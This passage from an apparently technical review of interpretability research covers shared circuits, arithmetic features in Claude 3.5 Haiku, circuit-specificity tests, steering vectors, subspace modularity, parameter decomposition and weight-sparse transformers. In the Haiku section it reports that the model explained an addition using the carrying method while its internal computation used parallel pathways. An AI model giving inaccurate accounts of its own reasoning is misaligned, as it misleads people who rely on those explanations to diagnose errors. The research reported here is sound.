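The researchers suspect that GPT-2 can't do this by itself because information about the requested object arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. A program can call `square` at any point, but a transformer passes through each layer only once per token, so a head can use only what earlier layers have computed. They suggest that a recurrent model could reuse the same heads on a second pass, much as HRM and TRM reuse their networks.

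Sharing may also depend on model size. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Some of XL's heads for the names task still acted as mover heads in the colour task, but other heads mattered more there. The larger model may therefore have several copies of the same mechanism, like the networks that learned addition twice, in which case editing one copy would leave the others unchanged.

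### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. To get around superposition, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses features, and people can label many of its 30 million features by reading the texts that activate them. The researchers traced how features affected one another on a single prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing those features in the original model.

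For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways working in parallel:

```
rough size:   near 36 + near 60        ->  sum is near 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9    ->  sum ends in 5
together:                                  95
```

When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the diagram for this longer conversation showed the same parallel pathways. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. Someone who trusted the model's explanation might look for the cause of a wrong sum in a carrying step that the model doesn't use.

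The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and so ended at minute 45. It was also active in a table of steadily rising costs, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

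That swap is good evidence that the model uses the feature in citations. The evidence for the two tables is weaker because it shows only that the feature was active where the addition would give the right digit.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely. When other features indicate that a multiplication remains, the 9 also feeds into the steps that produce 27. Csordás and colleagues suspected that their small networks had failed to learn this kind of routing. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. Their method treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss routing that works by changing where heads attend.

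Researchers found similar sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in each language, though they had to make the new features six times as strong as usual. Features also overlapped more between languages in this model than in a smaller one. A comparison of GPT-2 models suggested that larger models share less, but it measured sharing by counting attention heads, and a larger model can spread the same function over more heads.

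Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. These examples show that Claude can reuse a piece of arithmetic, but not how much of its reasoning works this way.

### Testing whether circuits are specific to their tasks

If shared components are evidence of a shared method, unrelated tasks should have different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this with five models of roughly two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

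For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of that task's lists. They measured consistency as the share of each example's list that was in the task's circuit.

A circuit's specificity gap is the fall in accuracy on its own task when it is disabled, minus the average fall on that task when one of the other circuits is disabled instead. Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 percentage points without the addition circuit, and by an average of 59 points without one of the other five circuits. The specificity gap is then 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the others are.

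| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median consistency (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably across examples. For most tasks, disabling them harmed performance more than disabling the same number of random components of the same types, so they would pass a common test of whether a circuit matters. But disabling another task's circuit harmed performance about as much. Disabling one of these circuits to remove a single ability would therefore probably damage several others.

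Disabling a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than the others, except in the names task, where it had no effect. But each circuit contained only the neurons that recurred across examples, and these made up only about 4% of the neurons the method marked as important on a typical example. Features from a sparse autoencoder did little better in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them. Other researchers look for modules along directions that span multiple neurons, or train sparse models, which have smaller circuits.

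The two discovery methods also disagreed about which components belonged to a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either, the same calculation behind the 78% for GPT-2. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of task, and someone who wants to locate the parts responsible for a behaviour could get very different answers depending on the method.

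### Why shared parts need not mean a shared algorithm

Tasks in a language model may share components without sharing an algorithm, just as a calculator and a music player both stop working without a computer's memory but use different algorithms. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge or putting tokens into a usable form. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself.

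Superposition is another explanation, since two tasks may use different features within the same head or MLP block. A researcher comparing lists of components would count this as sharing, although the tasks have no computation in common.

Li and Subramani disabled only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For every task except addition, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was partly an exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its components were disabled, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

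These results weaken the case for a shared subroutine in GPT-2 but don't refute it. Merullo and colleagues compared mainly attention heads, but MLP blocks accounted for much of the overlap in the newer test. Merullo and colleagues also identified what the heads did, predicted how a change would affect later heads, and found little overlap with two other tasks. However, they didn't disable the shared heads to see whether performance on unrelated tasks fell just as much. Li and Subramani acknowledge that sharing may be a strength, since a model with general operations for finding and copying information could apply them to new problems.

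Shared components are stronger evidence of shared computation when researchers also compare what those components produce. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that different judging tasks share about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B, and treats this as evidence of shared computation. Li and Subramani found a similar overlap across tasks that included unrelated ones, so that figure alone is weak evidence. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also compares the heads' outputs. On average, 73% of the heads it identifies for a task are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, and they produce the same outputs in both cases. This is better evidence of a common method, but only within a single task.

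Connections between components may distinguish tasks better than the components do. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits by their connections in five models. The models used similar circuits for calculations written in digits and in words. But they used different circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 and to spell it out, even though the input was the same. The circuits for arithmetic were also largely separate from those for grammar. Besides measuring overlap, the researchers kept only one task's connections intact and tested how well these supported another task.

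Unrelated tasks might therefore use the same blocks but connect them differently, which would reconcile this result with Li and Subramani's. But connections aren't stable either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66, and some worked poorly on other variants.

### The same heads on different tasks

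Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, examined what shared heads do when only the task changes. Their prompts listed three numbered facts, each stating whether one point in a network linked to another. One question asked whether the link in fact 1 was present, and the other asked the same about fact 2. They calculated the average difference between activations for the two questions from example prompts, then added it to an early layer while leaving the written question unchanged.

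After the edit, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers were the same. The researchers also tracked two attention heads in each model. When the written question asked about fact 1, the edit raised the share of each head's response that came from fact 2, by 79 and 97 percentage points for the two heads in Gemma and by 69 and 92 points for the two in Qwen.

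Labelling one of these heads "reads fact 1" would therefore be wrong as soon as the task changed. But the heads might still belong to a single procedure for reading the requested fact, since a subroutine's output also depends on its input, just as `square` returns different results for 3 and 4. Such a procedure wouldn't depend much on either head alone, because returning one of them to its original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer.

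Knowing the current task also helped Mohapatra and Bassett predict how one head would respond to a change in the other. It reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen, compared with a prediction averaged over both tasks. They made each prediction from measurements on the same prompt, so they haven't yet shown that they can predict a head's behaviour on new prompts.

Tasks with a similar structure can also work differently inside a model. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish. They converted Llama 3's activations at each layer into the words those activations most resembled. In the translation task, the intermediate answer, such as "authentic" for the input "bogus", typically appeared before the Spanish answer. When the model gave the birth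 year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear before the year. The patterns differed even between adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling.

The model's accuracy was only weakly related to the route it took. A second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results, which is evidence that the first method had not simply overlooked intermediate steps when it found no trace of them. A diagram of the task is therefore an unreliable guide to the steps the model takes, even when it answers correctly.

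A model can also fail to combine two steps that it can do separately. Among problems whose separate steps Llama 3 got right, the smallest version failed to combine them in 72% of cases and the 405-billion-parameter version in 39%. Larger versions failed less often, but the gains shrank as size increased. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, though it isn't clear how much of this improvement came from writing out intermediate steps.

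### Reasoning steps that researchers can inject

Researchers can also start from a recognisable step in a model's written reasoning and look for activations that produce it. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) call such steps algorithmic primitives. They worked mainly with Microsoft's Phi-4 on the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. One common shortcut is to always go to the nearest unvisited city.

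They saved Phi-4's activations as it wrote out solutions and sorted them into 50 clusters. People and a language model then read the text around each cluster to work out what the model was doing there. For a cluster such as "nearest neighbour", the researchers averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads (about 2% of the total) to get a vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activations:

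new activation = old activation + strength × vector

If the vector represents the step, adding it should make Phi-4 take that step more often. The table gives percentage changes from normal behaviour. A negative figure in the fourth column means Phi-4 added up a route's distances earlier.

| Vector added | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of routes tried | Position of first distance sum | Words about checking |
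|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56.1 | +72.0 | −73.6 | +104.3 |
| Generate a route | +4.8 | +143.9 | −76.0 | +25.0 |
| Compute distance | +22.2 | +36.5 | −86.5 | +198.9 |
| Compare and verify | +29.5 | +48.4 | −64.9 | +706.5 |

The matching vector has the largest effect in every column, but the side effects are also large. Adding the nearest-neighbour vector doubles the number of words about checking, and all four vectors make the first distance sum appear more than 60% earlier. Each figure is the largest effect found across several layers and strengths, so a typical injection would have a smaller effect. These measures describe what Phi-4 wrote, so an increase in words about checking does not necessarily mean that the model checked more effectively.

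Some vectors also worked on tasks other than the one they came from, which is closer to how programs reuse library functions. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for "first point" and "last point" from a simple exercise about paths and added them while Phi-4 was solving the travelling salesperson problem. Each vector made the model mention the matching city more often, with no significant effect on the other city. Vectors from competition mathematics, with labels such as "spatial reasoning" and "plan final answer", made Phi-4 try more routes and use the nearest-neighbour shortcut more. A reader would not expect either effect from those labels, so the labels are evidently poor descriptions of what the vectors transferred.

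Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training in reasoning, does better than Phi-4 on the travelling salesperson problem, although that training didn't target it. It used the clusters for checking, recalling instructions and choosing the nearest city more often than Phi-4, which tended either to try every route or to guess. This suggests that a model can improve without becoming larger by using its existing steps differently, but the training may also have improved the steps themselves.

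Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, report behaviour that fits this view. On text-transformation puzzles, reinforcement learning on multi-step problems taught models the individual steps as effectively as practising those steps directly. It also helped them solve problems that combined the steps in new ways. The evidence comes from theory and the models' answers, so it doesn't show where any reusable steps are inside the models.

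Lippl and colleagues also tried combining steps by adding their vectors. One vector came from finding the end of a path, and the other from choosing the larger reward. With the sum, Llama-3-8B could choose the path end with the larger reward nearly as well as it could after seeing worked examples. The method failed in some of the other models they tested, which may combine steps differently.

Injecting a vector shows that it can cause a step, but a model may normally produce that step in another way. Subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to compute distances, which is some evidence that the model normally uses that vector. It is less certain that the clusters are units of reasoning, because the researchers chose the number of clusters, some don't match any known algorithm, and some may contain several smaller steps.

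## Modules that cut across neurons: subspaces and parameter decomposition

Circuits made of attention heads overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, and circuits made of neurons varied from one example to the next. Both results could occur even in a well-organised network, if its modules don't line up with heads or neurons. Suppose two neurons have to keep track of how strongly a cloud of dots is moving, m, and how strongly it is coloured, c. The network could give each quantity its own neuron, or it could mix them:

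```
separate          rotated
n1 = m            n1 = 0.8m − 0.6c
n2 = c            n2 = 0.6m + 0.8c
```

If m is 5 and c is 10, the rotated neurons hold −2 and 11. Each neuron responds to both quantities, so someone who inspects them one at a time will find no specialisation. But a later layer can still recover both quantities exactly, with m as 0.8 × n1 + 0.6 × n2 and c as 0.8 × n2 − 0.6 × n1.

Silencing the first neuron changes the motion reading to 6.6 and the colour reading to 8.8. To remove motion alone, a researcher has to set the neurons to −6 and 8, which gives readings of 0 for motion and 10 for colour. The module for motion is therefore a direction that involves both neurons. In a larger network it would usually be a subspace, or set of directions.

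### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before:

- At the level of neurons, it is enough to sort the neurons into groups, one for each computation.
- At the level of rotations, the computations separate once someone rotates the activations, as in the example.
- At the level of bounded linear maps, the directions need not be at right angles.

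An example of the last kind is n1 = m + 0.8c and n2 = 0.6c. A rotation can't separate m from c here, because it keeps the angle between their directions. Dividing n2 by 0.6 gives c, and subtracting 0.8c from n1 then gives m. If the two directions were almost the same, this calculation would magnify tiny differences, so Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly the map may stretch the activations.

At each level they fit a map that divides a network's activations into a subspace for each of two tasks and a remainder. In recurrent networks, they choose the map so that each task's answer can be read from its own subspace. They then delete one subspace at every step while the network runs, and measure the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their double-dissociation index is

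smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

or zero if the result is negative. In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a cue for which one to report. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Part deleted | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
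| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. In these networks, neither grouping neurons nor rotating the activations gave an index much above zero. Deleting the remainder lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the separation is only partial.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Rodrigues and Kang got a similar result with their probes in HRM. A direction can carry information about something without the network depending on it.

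### Equal ability, different organisation

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons, each on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks with no computation in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth function that turns negative sums into values near zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1.

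| Level | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Specialised neurons made up 74% of the softplus neurons and 30% of the tanh neurons, according to a separate measure of how much each neuron varied during each task. Much of the separation between tasks in the tanh networks was in directions that did not align with individual neurons, so someone who looked only at neurons would have concluded that these networks had no modules for the tasks.

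Both kinds of network scored above 95% on all 11 tasks. Specialised neurons made the softplus networks easier to decompose, but these networks were not obviously better at the tasks, though a small advantage could be hard to detect when scores are this close to the maximum.

### Does the map find the modules or create them?

Any claim that a network carries out a particular procedure depends on a map from its activations to the steps of that procedure, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains. If the map is flexible enough, it can compute those steps itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, maps of unrestricted form can match any algorithm perfectly to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights.

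Restricting the map to linear functions makes failure possible, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists still consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive. It also cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, so the restriction can hide real structure.

Saha and colleagues tested whether their maps could produce a separation where none existed. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261 in this test. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The method also correctly found little or no separation when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added. The best index in that case was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh.

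These checks are good evidence that the maps found structure in the recurrent networks. The main figures for linear maps are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried. However, they selected the results for the overlapping tasks in the same way, and those tasks still didn't separate.

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues tested the subspaces by retrieval, without deleting anything. For vision, they rendered the same scenes in many artistic styles and fitted one subspace to content and another to style. In Swin-Base, images of the same style were 16.1 times as common among an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and the corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When the researchers were limited to grouping whole neurons, both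 ratios were close to 1. The main exception was the ResNet family, which retrieved style poorly at every level.

The language experiments separated grammar from meaning. For example, "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" has the same grammar as a sentence about how whales breathe, while a paraphrase of it keeps the meaning but changes the form. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the grammar subspace's relative advantage at finding sentences with matching grammar rose from 0.33 with grouped neurons to 0.94 with a linear map. For meaning, the advantage rose from 0.16 to 0.66, and a rotation did as well as the linear map.

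Shuffling the content and style labels brought the vision scores down to chance, so these maps also depend on something in the model. But retrieval only shows that the two kinds of information can be separated. The direction that predicted motion also carried information, yet removing it hardly affected the network. Saha and colleagues propose deletion tests as the next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition but not texture judgements.

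### Splitting the weights into pieces

To use this method, a researcher has to name two computations in advance and supply examples of each. Bushnaq and colleagues, who work mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from the weights and try to discover the parts. A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. For example:

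```
[2  1]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 0.5  −0.5]
[1  2]  =  [1.5  1.5]  +  [−0.5   0.5]
```

The first piece on the right responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the second to their difference. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the matrix outputs 3 and 3, and removing the second piece changes nothing because the difference between the inputs is zero. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the first piece contributes nothing and the second produces the whole output. Each calculation uses only one of the pieces, even though all four weights in the original matrix take part in both.

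One can split the same matrix in endlessly many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements:

- The pieces, together with a small leftover, must add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible should be necessary for any one input.
- The output should stay the same when someone removes the unnecessary pieces in any combination, wholly or partly.
- Each piece should be simple.

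A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but it can sometimes contain two unrelated mechanisms. Training therefore also penalises pieces that are needed too often, which makes them more likely to split.

A second neural network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0.3, multiplying that piece by any number from 0.3 to 1 should barely change the model's output. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates together.

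### Why the ablations are adversarial

Removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once isn't enough, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A description that omits both would miss something the model is doing.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate piece for every training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, and calls all the other pieces unnecessary there. These pieces would pass the simple test even though they amount to a lookup table. They would fail the stricter test, because leaving a random selection of the other pieces switched on would spoil the output.

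Nobody can test every combination of ablations, and random samples can miss the harmful ones. Suppose there are 10,000 unnecessary pieces, half of which raise a score by 0.01 and half of which lower it by 0.01. Removing each piece on a coin flip would typically change the score by about 0.5, since most of the effects cancel. Removing only those that lower it would raise the score by 50. In adversarial parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent to repeatedly adjust the ablations in whatever way increases the error, and train the pieces to keep the error low under those ablations.

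The same arithmetic explains why they don't demand complete robustness. An adversary can add up thousands of tiny effects that would never matter in practice, and no short description of the model would stay accurate under that. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

The adversary is the main addition to earlier versions of the method. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which estimated each part's importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of parts for each input. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and random ablations, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

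Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the random version to GPT-2 Small, but used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing two of them, which responded to "obe" and "Bryant", made the model much less likely to answer "basketball" and had little effect on the golf sentence. With so few examples, the training can use spare pieces to build a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this.

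### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 matrices containing about 28 million of these parameters, and left out the parameters that convert between tokens and activations. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces were necessary for each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

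The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With all the pieces switched on and the leftover removed, it was 2.72. With only the necessary pieces, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The readable part of the model is noticeably less capable than the whole. The adversary could also do much more damage with a longer search, raising a measure of the change in the model's predictions from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160.

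The pieces in the attention layers usually spread across several heads. In the second layer, one pair of pieces appears to direct attention to recent tokens in more than one head, and both pieces are needed for nearly every token. This may be partly why circuits made of whole heads are hard to tell apart, since a mechanism can span many heads and share them with other mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders, sparse substitutes for a model's MLP layers like the one Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. With the same number of active parts, the pieces preserved the model's predictions better under all three ways of counting those parts. But the pieces had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output separately. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, the pieces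 no longer had a clear lead, though they still performed better on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

The clearer advantage of parameter decomposition was in how it used extra capacity. A transcoder with more capacity tends to split one general feature into several narrow ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to capacity. With parameter decomposition, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity grew eightfold (these runs used a different threshold for counting a piece as in use). This is what we would expect if the method were finding parts that the model reuses rather than inventing new ones for each context.

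To compare how easy the parts were to interpret, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. They didn't run the test with people. Once they excluded parts with an estimated necessity below 0.1, the remaining parts did about as well as ordinary transcoders.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces needed for this prediction, again with adversarial ablations, and ended up with 150. The two strongest influences on "her" come through separate routes:

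```
"princess" -> female-related pieces in layer 0
           -> attention in layer 3 -> "her"

"lost"     -> verb-related pieces in layer 0
           -> pronoun-related piece in layer 2 -> "her"
```

The first route carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. Removing the last piece of this route from the original model changed the top prediction to "his". To move this specific information, the route uses part of a general-purpose mechanism for attending to the previous token, much as a program can call a shared subroutine.

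When the researchers repeated the search without an adversary, they found only six pieces, which formed almost exactly these two routes. With those six alone, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original. The six also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-piece circuit.

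The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits in earlier research have the same fault, because most methods for finding them use no adversary. Their larger circuit is more complete but much harder to read, and they explained only its main pathways.

They also ran the search on "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 pieces in the first circuit, 95 appeared at the same positions in the second, including those that use the verb to predict a pronoun. The pieces carrying "female" were absent, and the route from "prince" used pieces that respond to both sexes, though more often to men. This suggests that the model treats "his" as the default. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his".

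### Changing one piece

Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a piece of the model that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

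A follow-up post from Goodfire, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, tested whether the pieces' labels could predict the side effects of an edit. The edit was meant to remove the same model's ability to predict German while preserving English. The first attempt rescaled 16 pieces and often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well, because most of these pieces, according to their labels, dealt with foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone.

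Rescaling just that piece reduced performance on German to chance with little damage to English, using about 4 German tokens for training, whereas LoRA needed 32. The single-piece edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training had protected only English, while LoRA often damaged both. The edit did damage Italian, and a closer look suggested that the piece was not purely German. The label was accurate enough to improve the edit, but someone relying on it would not have expected the damage to Italian.

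The comparison of 4 tokens with 32 leaves out the German text that the researchers had already used to decompose the model and label its pieces.

### Assuming modularity, and testing for it

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that each input uses only some of a network's mechanisms. Without that kind of modularity, they say, nobody could divide a network into separate working parts. Their training also rewards descriptions in which few pieces are necessary, so finding that few are necessary is weaker evidence of modularity than it would be from a neutral method.

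The result is still some evidence, because a network that needed all its weights for every token could not have kept most of its performance with 2% of the pieces. But the rise in error from 2.71 to 2.94 could come from imperfect training or from computation that is spread across many pieces, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. One reply in the discussion of the method's announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, also concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

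Lee and colleagues test whether a network can be decomposed. They divide a classifier into smaller, distinct components and check whether these together make the same decisions as the original. They focus on inputs near a boundary between two classes, where a slight change can alter the answer, because two networks can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree there. Language transformers mostly passed, while vision models often failed. Saha and colleagues, however, separated content from style in most of their vision models, so a network may be divisible for one purpose but not for another.

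The announcement describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. The model decomposed so far has 67 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models in the tests of agent skills, has about 4,200 times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say the method needs to use less computation and needs a better adversary and more accurate estimates of which pieces are necessary. People would also need help interpreting the results, since even this small model used 150 pieces to predict one pronoun. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate that work, but so far they have traced the routes by hand.

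## Networks trained to be easier to read: sparse weights and mixtures of experts

Parameter decomposition is a way to find a network's parts after ordinary training has mixed them together. Researchers can also change the training so that the parts are easier to find. Two small examples used simulated evolution. Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that networks became modular when their goal kept switching between problems made from the same subproblems. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and produced modular networks by penalising connections.

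The networks received eight pixels and had to report whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. In some runs, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced, while in others, shorter connections also gave networks an advantage. After 25,000 generations, a standard measure of modularity was 0.42 in the runs that favoured shorter connections and 0.18 in those that selected only for accuracy. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs that favoured shorter connections and in none of the others.

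The median network evolved with a connection penalty also got every pattern right, compared with 98% for the median network without one. Clune and colleagues then took networks with perfect scores from both groups and changed the question from "both halves" to "either half". Networks evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, and the others took 65. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks evolved under the same penalty arranged their modules in a hierarchy, and that this hierarchy helped them adapt even after controlling for modularity.

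The pixel problem suits modules because it divides into two parts. But the cost also increased modularity, though less, on a problem that needs all eight pixels at once, so wiring can look modular even when the task has no separate parts.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a much harsher limit on language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights by magnitude in each matrix to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the limit is two, only 0.9 and −1.2 are kept. Training still calculates updates for the weights set to zero, so a lost connection can return if its weight grows large enough. The limit tightens gradually, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each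 neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave every node (a neuron or another single channel) an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the error and the number of nodes left on low. A node that is off stays at its average activation, so it no longer responds to the input. Each circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

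One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and in simplified form it works like this:

```
token:           print    ("    hello
quote here?        0       1      0
which kind?        0      +1      0
```

An early MLP block computes both rows. A later attention head uses the first row to find the opening quote, then copies the number from the second row to the end of the string. The number is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts. The components in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so even here the module isn't fully separate.

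Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, one bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates a simple list from a nested one. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as a simple one.

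Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed too. The circuit had therefore helped them predict an error on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues took about a day to work out each of the three circuits by hand, and they chose tasks that looked simple. The bracket circuit is also much more entangled than the quote circuit. It has 283 connections to the rest of the network, even after the researchers left out some of its parts.

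### What sparse weights cost

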